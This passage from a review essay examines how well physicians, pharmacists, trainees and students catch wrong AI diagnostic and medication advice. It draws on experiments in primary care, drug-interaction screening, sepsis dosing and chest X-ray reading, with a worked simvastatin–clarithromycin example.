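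Seeing a correct suggestion was associated with a gain of about 18 points in diagnostic accuracy, and seeing a wrong one with a loss of about 18. The assistant was right more often than wrong, so the doctors did slightly better with it overall. Their first diagnosis was correct in 56.4% of assisted consultations and 50.8% of the others. If the gain and loss stayed equal, an assistant that was wrong more than half the time would do net harm. The numbers in the right-hand column are very small, and this calculation does not account for the same doctors and cases appearing more than once.

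The table also shows that the assistant's written suggestions tended to be wrong in the cases doctors found harder, as in the lung pathology trial. Without seeing the assistant's output, doctors were right in 64% of the cases it got right and in only 30% of those it got wrong.

Results were more favourable on the study's main measure, which let doctors submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones, a statistically significant improvement. With three diagnoses, a doctor can add the assistant's idea without giving up their own, so a wrong suggestion does less harm. This may better reflect primary care, where doctors often leave several possibilities open until test results arrive.

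Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds longer on average, but the timing doesn't show whether doctors spent the extra time checking its suggestions or reading the screen. They could check a suggestion by asking the patient another question, but not by consulting a reference, because the researchers had ruled out other aids. The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest cases, while in the easiest quarter doctors did slightly better without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They defined a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors had failed on it, so a case that a few doctors missed by bad luck would look hard and then appear to benefit from the assistant. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

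### Trainees who were looking for mistakes

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) asked participants only to check AI answers, whereas physicians in the experiments above did so while trying to diagnose a patient. The study recruited 142 general practice trainees at four centres in China and analysed the responses of 137, whose average age was 26. They read GPT-4o's answers and explanations to questions from a general medicine exam and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o had made these mistakes itself, and senior doctors had identified them beforehand.

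The typical trainee rejected 26% of the wrong answers. The trainees also failed to accept 14% of the correct answers, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. Their overall accuracy was 55%, and a trainee who accepted everything would have scored 50%. Their average d′ was 0.39. This measure compares how readily people accept correct and incorrect answers, and is zero when they can't distinguish them.

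These rates would make the trainees poor reviewers of a model that is usually right. GPT-4o answered about 81% of the full exam correctly. In 100 such answers, a trainee with the same habits would doubt about five of the 19 wrong ones and about 11 of the 81 correct ones, so most of the doubted answers would be correct.

The trainees did worst on the section with clinical cases, where GPT-4o was also weakest, with an accuracy of only 44% after expert review. Trainees who frequently used AI tended to apply stricter standards, possibly because they had learned from seeing its errors, but very few trainees were frequent users.

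Other authors have repeated the 55% as though it were the share of errors caught. Colson and Ballard write that trainees identified "deliberately constructed" hallucinations with a mean accuracy of 55%, but the errors were not deliberate and the figure covers correct answers as well as wrong ones. The original paper's abstract encourages the mistake by describing 55% as the accuracy of "detecting these hallucinations". The middle level of checking is meant to catch this kind of error, which a reader would miss by checking only that the paper exists and contains the number.

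The study tested what trainees could recognise from memory. The researchers held the sessions in groups to stop participants from looking things up. A trainee with a textbook and enough time would surely catch more errors. But trainees have to doubt an answer before they look it up, and in this study they accepted three quarters of the wrong answers.

Colson and Ballard also cite a study in which final-year medical students correctly evaluated a median of 56% of LLM responses when they had to give an accurate justification. The two percentages are close but not directly comparable, because this test was harder: students got no credit for lucky guesses.

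### Students and persuasive explanations

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements into three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI-generated explanations and one received misleading ones. The misleading explanations were about as long as the correct ones and often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

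In the news report *Study*, Solan (2026) reports that students answered 21% of questions correctly without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. In the misleading group, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. That option therefore made up about 64% of all answers in the misleading group and about 20% in the group without explanations.

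Licensing questions usually offer at least four options, so a student who guessed would get up to about 25% right. The 21% is therefore no better than guessing could produce. The questions were evidently too hard for the students, and most of the correct answers that the misleading group lost may have been lucky guesses. The trial shows how readily people follow an explanation when they lack the knowledge to judge it, but it is weak evidence about physicians, who usually have some of that knowledge.

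The small benefit of correct explanations is also puzzling. A student who simply followed one would have picked the right option, and students in the misleading group were quite willing to follow theirs. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for such students and this task, false AI guidance does more harm than correct guidance does good. But the misleading explanations may have pointed more clearly to one option, which could produce the same pattern.

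Students rated their confidence at 1.42 on a three-point scale without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. This matters for checking because doubt usually prompts clinicians to consult a reference or a colleague, and misleading explanations reduced students' doubt about as much as correct ones did.

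Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, call this a "plausibility trap", but they note that the test setting was artificial and that no experienced clinician supervised the students. They contrast the test with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI under supervision on hospital placements. Students who used AI more went on to report higher AI literacy, but self-reported scores can't show that they became better at catching errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year students that began with a lecture on AI's limitations. The students still did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence on their diagnoses.

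### How far the studies can be compared

The five main experiments differ in who did the checking, how often the AI was wrong and whether anyone asked the participants to look for errors.

| Participants | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Asked to look for errors? | Outcome when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians with AI training, Pakistan | Half, in one of two groups | Apparently not | First diagnosis right in roughly 62% of cases (estimate) |
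| 225 physicians, neurocritical care cases | Not stated | Apparently not | Harmful decision in 49.4% of targeted decisions |
| 13 family doctors, Spain | 36% of assisted consultations | Apparently not | First diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% |
| 137 general practice trainees, China | Half | Yes | 26% of wrong answers rejected |
| 111 medical students | All, in one of three groups | Apparently not | 9% of questions answered correctly |

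The trainees, the only people whose task was to find errors, had the lowest true catch rate in the table. This is weak evidence against such instructions, because the trainees were also young, worked from memory and faced exam questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. A fairer test would give similar physicians the same cases with and without the instruction. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a test close to this at a Japanese university hospital. Ten physicians had to judge whether the AI's diagnoses were right, and ten others used the system without that step. The first group judged the AI correctly 61.5% of the time, but their own diagnoses were no better than the control group's (41.5% correct against 46%, a difference that could easily be chance). When they misjudged the AI, they reached the right diagnosis in only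 20.8% of cases.

The studies probably differed more in access to other sources than in their instructions. The Lahore physicians could consult references, whereas the Madrid doctors and the Chinese trainees could not. This might partly explain why the Lahore physicians did comparatively well, although their cases may have been easier. Physicians at work have references, colleagues and a real patient to question, but they have less time than the Lahore trial allowed. Someone reviewing AI-drafted messages or discharge summaries may have dozens to get through.

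Three of the five experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. A more accurate model would make fewer of the mistakes that the trainees and the Madrid doctors encountered, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The results with planted errors depend more on how persuasive a wrong answer is than on the model's accuracy, and there is little reason to expect better-written answers to be less persuasive.

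Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a dermatology experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing rationale. In dermatology, physicians can look at the skin lesion as well as the AI's text, just as radiologists can look at a mammogram. In most of the written cases, physicians had only a description of the patient to compare with the AI's fluent argument.

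## How well do prescribers and pharmacists check AI medication advice?

A drug interaction usually shows no sign until it has started to do harm, so prescribers and pharmacists have to check an AI's advice against what they know or a drug reference.

Prescribers and pharmacists usually look up drug interactions in a curated database such as Lexidrug or Micromedex. Its editors study the literature on a pair of drugs and write an entry on how the drugs interact, how severe the result may be, how strong the evidence is and what the prescriber should do. Everyone who looks up the same pair gets the same entry. The main weakness is that an entry isn't specific to a patient. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* that standard interaction alerts often ignore the patient's situation and therefore warn too often.

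An LLM writes a new answer to each question, often after retrieving passages from articles and textbooks. The answer can take into account the patient's kidney function and other drugs if the prescriber mentions them. But no editor has reviewed the answer, and the model may fill gaps in the literature with its own inferences.

### A wrong answer about simvastatin

Suppose a 74-year-old man takes simvastatin to lower his cholesterol and develops a chest infection. His doctor asks an LLM whether she can add the antibiotic clarithromycin, and it answers that she can do so without concern.

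This is wrong and potentially dangerous. The body breaks down simvastatin with an enzyme called CYP3A4, which clarithromycin strongly inhibits. Simvastatin levels in the blood can then rise several-fold, which can damage muscle and, in severe cases, cause kidney failure. The manufacturers rule out the combination in their labelling.

The doctor could spot the error from memory if she knew that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin and that clarithromycin blocks it. A vaguer memory that "these antibiotics interact with statins" would also make her stop, but would be little help in deciding what to do next, because azithromycin, a related antibiotic, has little effect on the enzyme. If she remembers none of this, she has to doubt the answer enough to look it up. The search is quick if she knows the patient takes simvastatin, but her records may not show it if a doctor in another health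 system prescribed it.

Other kinds of error need different knowledge, as variations on the same case show.

| Error in the advice | Example | What the reviewer needs to know or look up |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interaction | Clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin | Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin |
| Invented interaction | Amoxicillin is dangerous with simvastatin | References list no important interaction between the two |
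| Wrong severity | With clarithromycin and simvastatin, it is enough to watch for muscle pain | The labelling rules out the combination |
| Wrong remedy | Use erythromycin instead of clarithromycin | Erythromycin inhibits the same enzyme, and the labelling rules it out too |
| Advice that ignores the patient | Pause simvastatin and give the usual dose of clarithromycin, although the patient has severe kidney disease and takes colchicine for gout | The kidney function result and the full drug list, since severe kidney disease calls for less clarithromycin, and clarithromycin can raise colchicine to fatal levels |

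The last error is probably the hardest to catch by looking things up. Pausing simvastatin solves the interaction the doctor asked about, so a reference on that pair of drugs would confirm the advice. She would find the problem only by checking the antibiotic against everything else she knows about the patient.

### What a competent check involves

*Cognitive task analysis of clinicians drug-drug interaction management during patient care* (Russ-Jara, Elkhadragy and colleagues, 2023) studied how clinicians handle real drug interactions. Physicians, pharmacists and nurse practitioners at a US veterans' medical centre reported incidents in which an interaction could have seriously harmed a patient. The researchers interviewed them for an hour about each selected incident and analysed 20 incidents. They divided the clinicians' work into four steps: detecting a possible interaction, interpreting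 it and planning a response, deciding what to prescribe, and carrying out the solution. Clinicians used 19 different cues in the first two steps.

*Knowing how clinicians make real-world decisions about drug-drug interactions* (Medical Xpress, 2024), a press release about the study, lists six factors, all relevant to the simvastatin case. The doctor would consider how severe the interaction could be, what kind of harm it could do, how long the patient would be exposed to it, whether his age or kidney function raises his risk, how much he needs each drug, and what would make an alternative safer. A course of clarithromycin often lasts only about a week, and a patient can usually miss a week of simvastatin without much harm. Pausing the statin is therefore often reasonable here, but pausing would be a bad choice if, instead of simvastatin, he were taking a drug he could not safely stop.

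Most of these cues are about the patient, so an LLM can use them only if the prescriber provides them or the software can read the patient's record. Checking whether two drugs interact is only a small part of the review.

The researchers chose incidents in which clinicians had recognised the problem and acted on it, so their model describes successful checks and doesn't show how often clinicians make them. Many interviewees were surprised at how much had gone into a decision they had made quickly.

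Pharmacists appear to work in a similar way. *Community pharmacists' decision-making patterns in clinical prescription checking*, a 2025 simulation study, found that they started with the patient's characteristics and then considered the drugs and the patient's history. In one case, an older man who had also taken the antidepressant citalopram was prescribed the painkiller naproxen. Pharmacists recognised the risk of stomach bleeding and noticed that the prescription included nothing to protect his stomach.

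However, pharmacists often miss drug interactions. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists' knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* (2026), researchers presented pharmacists with simulated requests for drugs that interact. Pharmacists recognised the interaction between phenytoin, a seizure drug, and the anticoagulant warfarin in 29.4% of cases, and between phenytoin and the antifungal fluconazole in 7.7%. In both scenarios, they dispensed the two drugs together every time. Pharmacists who miss an interaction unaided are unlikely to object when an AI misses it too, unless the AI's advice leads them to consult a reference.

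### How LLM tools compare with a curated database

The preprint *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI, a commercial tool that retrieves sources before it answers, with Lexidrug. The researchers tested both on 280 drug pairs whose interactions the literature describes as clinically important. The tools gave the same type of mechanism in more than 99% of cases but often differed on what the interaction meant for treatment.

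| | Lexidrug | ClinicalKey AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended avoiding the combination | 110 pairs | 174 pairs |
| Recommended modifying the treatment | 108 pairs | 32 pairs |
| Rated the evidence as high | 23.5% | 85% |
| Gave information on how soon the effect starts | 193 pairs | 276 pairs |
| Suggested alternative drugs | 150 pairs | 278 pairs |

The 99% agreement covers only the type of interaction, meaning whether one drug changes how the body handles the other or the two drugs' effects combine or conflict. A tool can identify the type correctly and still give bad advice. Every pair tested had a known interaction, so the test also doesn't show how often the tool wrongly reports interactions between drugs that are safe together.

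Both sources classed simvastatin with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors as a major interaction and advised avoiding the combination. Clarithromycin is one of these inhibitors, so a current tool of this kind would probably get the clarithromycin question right. ClinicalKey AI's more typical fault in this comparison was excessive caution, which can also harm patients. Some cancer drugs, such as erlotinib, need stomach acid to be absorbed properly, and acid-reducing drugs can cut the amount that reaches the blood by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often advised against combining the two. A prescriber who followed this advice might leave a patient's stomach symptoms untreated or switch the patient to a less effective cancer drug.

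The evidence ratings matter because a prescriber may reasonably decide not to verify a "high evidence" warning any further. The preprint suggests that the tool treats a detailed article in a respected journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few patients. The tool also named alternative drugs for nearly every pair, but the researchers counted these suggestions without testing whether they were safe.

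Lexidrug is an imperfect standard because curated databases disagree with each other and some of the AI's stricter ratings may reflect newer research. The comparison therefore measures agreement with Lexidrug rather than accuracy. It also covers only one tool, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Planning a patient's full medication regimen is harder than answering a question about two drugs. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), seven critical care clinicians reviewed regimens that LLMs had written for eight intensive care cases. They found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen, depending on the model, and life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of regimens. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2, all long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current tools. The study also doesn't show what share of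 the errors the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many they missed.

### Pharmacists with and without an LLM

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether an LLM helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 complex cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 errors based on ones that hospital pharmacists had reported. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed some cases with output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others without it, in random order. They had 90 minutes for each set of seven or eight cases and could consult the hospitals' guidelines. A response counted as correct if it identified the problem, proposed a suitable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

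The LLM alone found 51% of the errors, the pharmacists alone 46%, and the pharmacists with the LLM 61%. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six participants. The LLM's figure comes from an earlier stage of the study, in which the researchers compared several models and picked the best, so it may slightly overstate the LLM's performance.

The results on false warnings are more informative about checking. Precision, the share of flagged problems that matched the expert panel's list, was 35% for the LLM alone, 52% for the pharmacists alone and 57% for the two together. These rates can be used to estimate roughly how many unfounded warnings there were for every 100 real errors.

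| | Real errors found | Warnings that matched no real error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 51 | 95 |
| Pharmacist alone | 46 | 42 |
| Pharmacist with LLM | 61 | 46 |

The pharmacists seem to have discarded most of the LLM's unfounded warnings, since they made only slightly more unfounded warnings with its help than without it. This is encouraging evidence that pharmacists can reject invented or irrelevant problems when they review a case carefully, although the estimate combines averages from a very small study.

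The pharmacists did less well at using the LLM's correct warnings. With the LLM, they found 61% of the errors. If the pharmacists and the LLM had missed errors independently, and the pharmacists had kept every correct warning, they would have found about 74% (1 − 0.49 × 0.54). Either the pharmacists and the LLM tended to miss the same errors, as people and AI did in the lung pathology trial, or the pharmacists dismissed some correct warnings.

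Pharmacists using the LLM found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the LLM alone and roughly 44% for pharmacists alone, judging by the reported 1.5-fold improvement. But pharmacists did worse on wrong doses with the LLM (43%) than without it (52%). Ong, Jin and colleagues suggest that the model lacked current, carefully selected dosing information. Pharmacists may have accepted doses they would otherwise have questioned because the LLM did not flag them, which would be an omission error. The nine-point difference in this one category could also be due to chance.

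Better detection in a simulation may not change prescribing in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 cluster-randomised trial, found no evidence that LLM support changed correct antibiotic use or incorrect antimalarial prescribing, though its estimates were imprecise.

The errors in the Singapore study were in the prescriptions, and the researchers did not alter the LLM's advice. None of these studies planted errors in an LLM's advice about drug interactions and counted how many of them prescribers caught. This gap is serious because hospitals would rely on prescribers to catch such errors. Researchers have tested prescribers with wrong rule-based alerts and pharmacists with displays of an AI's uncertainty, but the closest evidence on AI advice about treatment comes from experiments on antidepressants, sepsis and an imaginary disease.

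### Wrong advice about antidepressants and sepsis

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of depression. Some cases came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model and one of several kinds of explanation. The clinicians' choices matched those of a panel of expert psychopharmacologists about as often with the recommendations as without them.

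An average like this could hide gains from good recommendations and losses from bad ones. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on a psychiatric prescribing tool, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice.

Nagendran and colleagues ran an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The researchers had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe both treatments for written cases. Doctors who saw an AI's suggested doses prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. When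 the suggestion came with a simple explanation, the difference was about the same, at 85 ml per hour. Doctors who were enthusiastic about AI followed the suggestions no more closely than those who were not.

The experiment shows that AI advice can change the doses clinicians choose, but not whether those changes were improvements. The researchers did not compare good advice with bad, which would have been hard except in extreme cases because there was no agreed correct dose.

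In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each physician examined six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

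Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Including cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%. Junior physicians asked for this help much more often than senior ones, and their combined figure was 94%, compared with 91% for senior physicians. In some of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind, but this changed the dose only 5% of the time.

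These catch rates are much higher than in most experiments on diagnosis, and the design helps to explain why. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, they knew that nobody had tested the AI on live patients, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop it. An extreme dose also looks wrong to anyone who treats sepsis regularly. It is harder to spot the error in a statement that a patient on simvastatin can take clarithromycin, because it resembles hundreds of correct statements about other pairs of drugs.

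The physicians also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose an AI gave unsafe advice in 10 of 1,000 cases and these rates stayed the same. Physicians would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Many of those 287 stops would reflect ordinary disagreement about doses and do no harm, but a hospital could not assume that each stop meant the AI had made a dangerous mistake.

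Rejecting advice doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Festor and colleagues measured how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

An influence score of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. For example, a physician who starts at 0.10 units of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.14 has a score of 0.04/0.40, or 0.1. The scores for safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly, but with so few physicians, this is weak evidence that the influence was equal. Equal influence would be a concern, because the same score means a larger change in dose when the recommendation is further from the physician's own choice.

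### Where physicians looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable eye-tracking data from 19 physicians, half of those in the mock ward. These physicians paused their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. They looked at the four kinds of explanation on the screen only slightly more when the advice was unsafe (94 pauses against 75), a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample.

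Unsafe advice also did not lead physicians to look more at the patient's chart or monitor. They had examined the patient minutes earlier and formed a view of the right dose, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation without looking again. They would probably need another look to catch an error that depends on a detail they had not noticed, such as a kidney function result.

### Poor advice in difficult cases

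Less obvious errors are a harder test. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The AI improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice based on this system.

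Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendations would have led to the optimal treatment in only 31.8%. The recommendations were therefore not optimal in the other 68.2% of decisions, and physicians still chose the optimal treatment in at least 36% of those (24.5 of the 68.2 percentage points). The share is higher if they also rejected some optimal recommendations.

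Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think even a weak recommendation can prompt physicians to reconsider their assessment. If so, a clear suggestion could be useful even when it is wrong, as long as the reviewer has the expertise to dispute it. These physicians all specialized in the kind of decision they faced.

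### When outcomes contradict the AI

Prescribers can also learn that a system is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an imaginary disease and drug. The participants were physicians recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

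In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "high sensitivity" and 56% of those labeled "low sensitivity". Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high sensitivity" group and 51 for the "low sensitivity" group. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, but this rating had no detectable relation to how often they gave the drug.

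The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but about 14 of the 30 others. The gap arose entirely because physicians gave the drug to fewer patients in the second group. To discover this, they would have had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups instead of overall recoveries.

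The drug in the second experiment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero. They had plenty of evidence for this, since they left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those recover anyway.

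These physicians could not draw on medical knowledge, because the disease and the drug were made up. Following the only expert-looking information available was arguably sensible at first. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that physicians might have been more sceptical if they had known the AI was experimental. These points do not fully excuse the final ratings, because the physicians were rating what the drug had done for patients they had just seen.

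Real prescribers usually get slower and less complete feedback than this. If a patient on simvastatin develops muscle pain two weeks after starting clarithromycin, a different doctor may see him and blame the infection. Most patients who take the two drugs together come to no obvious harm, so a doctor who follows the wrong advice will usually see nothing to contradict it.

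## Does checking fail more often outside the reviewer's specialty?

The critical care physicians who rejected much of the poor sepsis advice were working in their own field, but many people who check AI advice are not. An emergency doctor may have to read a chest X-ray at night because no radiologist is on duty, and a family doctor sees rashes that a dermatologist would recognise at once. AI advice could be especially valuable to these doctors because they are more likely to be wrong without it. But their lack of specialist knowledge may also stop them noticing when the advice is wrong.

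### Specialty, seniority and practice at the task

Studies often divide reviewers into "experts" and "novices", but these labels can refer to specialty, seniority or task practice. Specialty is the field in which a clinician trained, such as radiology. Seniority is career stage, which researchers usually measure by years of experience or by whether the clinician has finished training. Task practice is how often the clinician has done the task that the AI is helping with.

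Seniority, specialty and experience with a particular task often go together, but not always. A cardiologist with 25 years' experience may be a beginner at judging moles. A second-year radiology trainee may already have read thousands of chest X-rays. An emergency physician is not a radiologist but looks at chest X-rays on most shifts.

A hospital needs to know whether specialty, seniority or practice at the task matters when clinicians check AI suggestions. If it is specialty, the hospital should send AI-read scans to a specialist. If it is seniority, junior doctors need supervision when they use the AI, whatever their field. If it is task practice, a generalist might become a good checker by working through a few hundred cases with known answers. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the least experienced readers did worst with wrong suggestions, but every reader was a radiologist, so the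 experiment can't separate specialty from the other two.

### How missing knowledge could weaken a check

An AI might report that a chest X-ray is normal when air has leaked around the top of one lung and partly collapsed it. A radiologist who examines the image may notice the leak and, because it contradicts the report, have a reason to look more closely. A doctor who can't reach an answer independently has nothing to compare with the report, so they see no disagreement and stop checking before they look for evidence.

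The doctor could still scan the image for anything odd. To do that well, they need to know what a normal lung looks like and where readers tend to miss things, such as the tops of the lungs and the area behind the heart. Without this knowledge, the thin line marking the edge of a collapsed lung looks like any other line.

The doctor is then left with the advice itself, and may judge it by how confident, detailed or fluent it seems. Experiments with lay people give some evidence of this. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), three dermatologists rated the quality of an AI's explanations of skin images. When the AI was right, lay people trusted explanations written by an LLM more than heatmaps or pictures of similar cases, and the difference was clearer when the explanations were poor. They seem to have responded more to how the explanations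 were written than to their content. Orson Xu, who led the study, told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

Clinicians who lack the knowledge to check an AI suggestion can still avoid a failed check if they recognize the gap and ask for help. When such requests were included, junior physicians in Festor's mock sepsis ward did about as well as senior ones. Most image-reading experiments give participants nobody to ask, so these experiments may underestimate how well non-specialists check AI advice in hospitals where they can reach a specialist.

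### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

The most direct comparison of specialists and non-specialists is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). Its participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant judged eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two.

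Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. The participating radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often.

The paper reports how many physicians rejected both wrong diagnoses and how many rejected neither. Each group's catch rate follows from these figures. The last row of the table is an estimate based on the reported gap in accuracy between cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice.

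| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected neither | 28% | 42% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 38% |
| Accepted correct advice (estimate) | 90% | 75% |

The radiologists caught more of the errors but still missed half of them in their own specialty. The researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong, so these catch rates don't measure how often physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

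Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points. This gap is a poor measure of checking, so the similarity is weak evidence that specialty hardly matters. A physician who accepted or rejected advice by tossing a coin would score 50% with both kinds of advice and have no gap, without checking anything.

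Comparing each group's rejection rates for wrong and correct advice is more informative. The radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the correct ones. The other physicians rejected 38% and 25%, so a rejection from them was a much weaker sign that the advice was wrong. d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was about 1.3 for the radiologists. It was about 0.4 for the other physicians, roughly the same as for the Chinese general practice trainees.

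This difference would matter a lot with a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI errs in 50 of 1,000 X-rays and these rates stay the same. Radiologists would object to 25 of the wrong diagnoses and about 90 of the correct ones, so more than one in five of their objections would be justified. The other physicians would object to 19 of the wrong diagnoses and about 235 of the correct ones, so only about one in 13 of their objections would be justified. A hospital that acted on all of these physicians' objections would introduce far more errors than it removed.

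The quality ratings fit the proposed mechanism. On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas known to be easy to misread on X-rays. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians may rely too much on advice when they don't know about these pitfalls.

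In the same experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but among the other physicians, experience made no detectable difference. Experience may improve checking mainly when it includes a lot of practice at the task. However, the other physicians had fewer years of experience on average, so their experience varied less and any effect would have been harder to detect. The two groups therefore differed in experience as well as specialty. Nothing the researchers measured, including experience, significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice.

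As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody read the images without advice, so the results can't show how many errors the wrong advice caused.

### Who benefits from arrows on the image?

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians. This time all the advice was correct. Half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on.

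The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (*p* = 0.12). The non-radiologists were right in 86.8% of cases when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, which is close to the radiologists' 88.0% when they saw no arrows and believed it came from a colleague.

This evidence that non-specialists benefit more is weaker than it looks. The benefit was statistically significant in one group and not the other, but it differed by only about two points between them, and the main analysis did not test that difference. The radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right in most cases. The arrows seemed to help them substantially too on the hardest X-ray.

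Since all the advice was correct, a participant who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. If the arrows only made people more willing to agree, scores would have risen without any improvement in diagnostic skill. The same arrows on a wrong diagnosis might have made physicians more willing to accept it. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would also have failed to dismiss wrong advice, and call for research on how explanations affect reliance on it.

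The later experiment better separates specialty from seniority. Its non-radiologists had slightly more professional experience than its radiologists, 10.8 years on average against 9.5, but the radiologists had about twice the odds of a correct answer. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Seniority therefore can't explain the radiologists' advantage, although their greater practice at reading X-rays can. In this experiment, however, the radiologists were better only at recognising good advice.

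### Skin disease and the physicians who had little to lose

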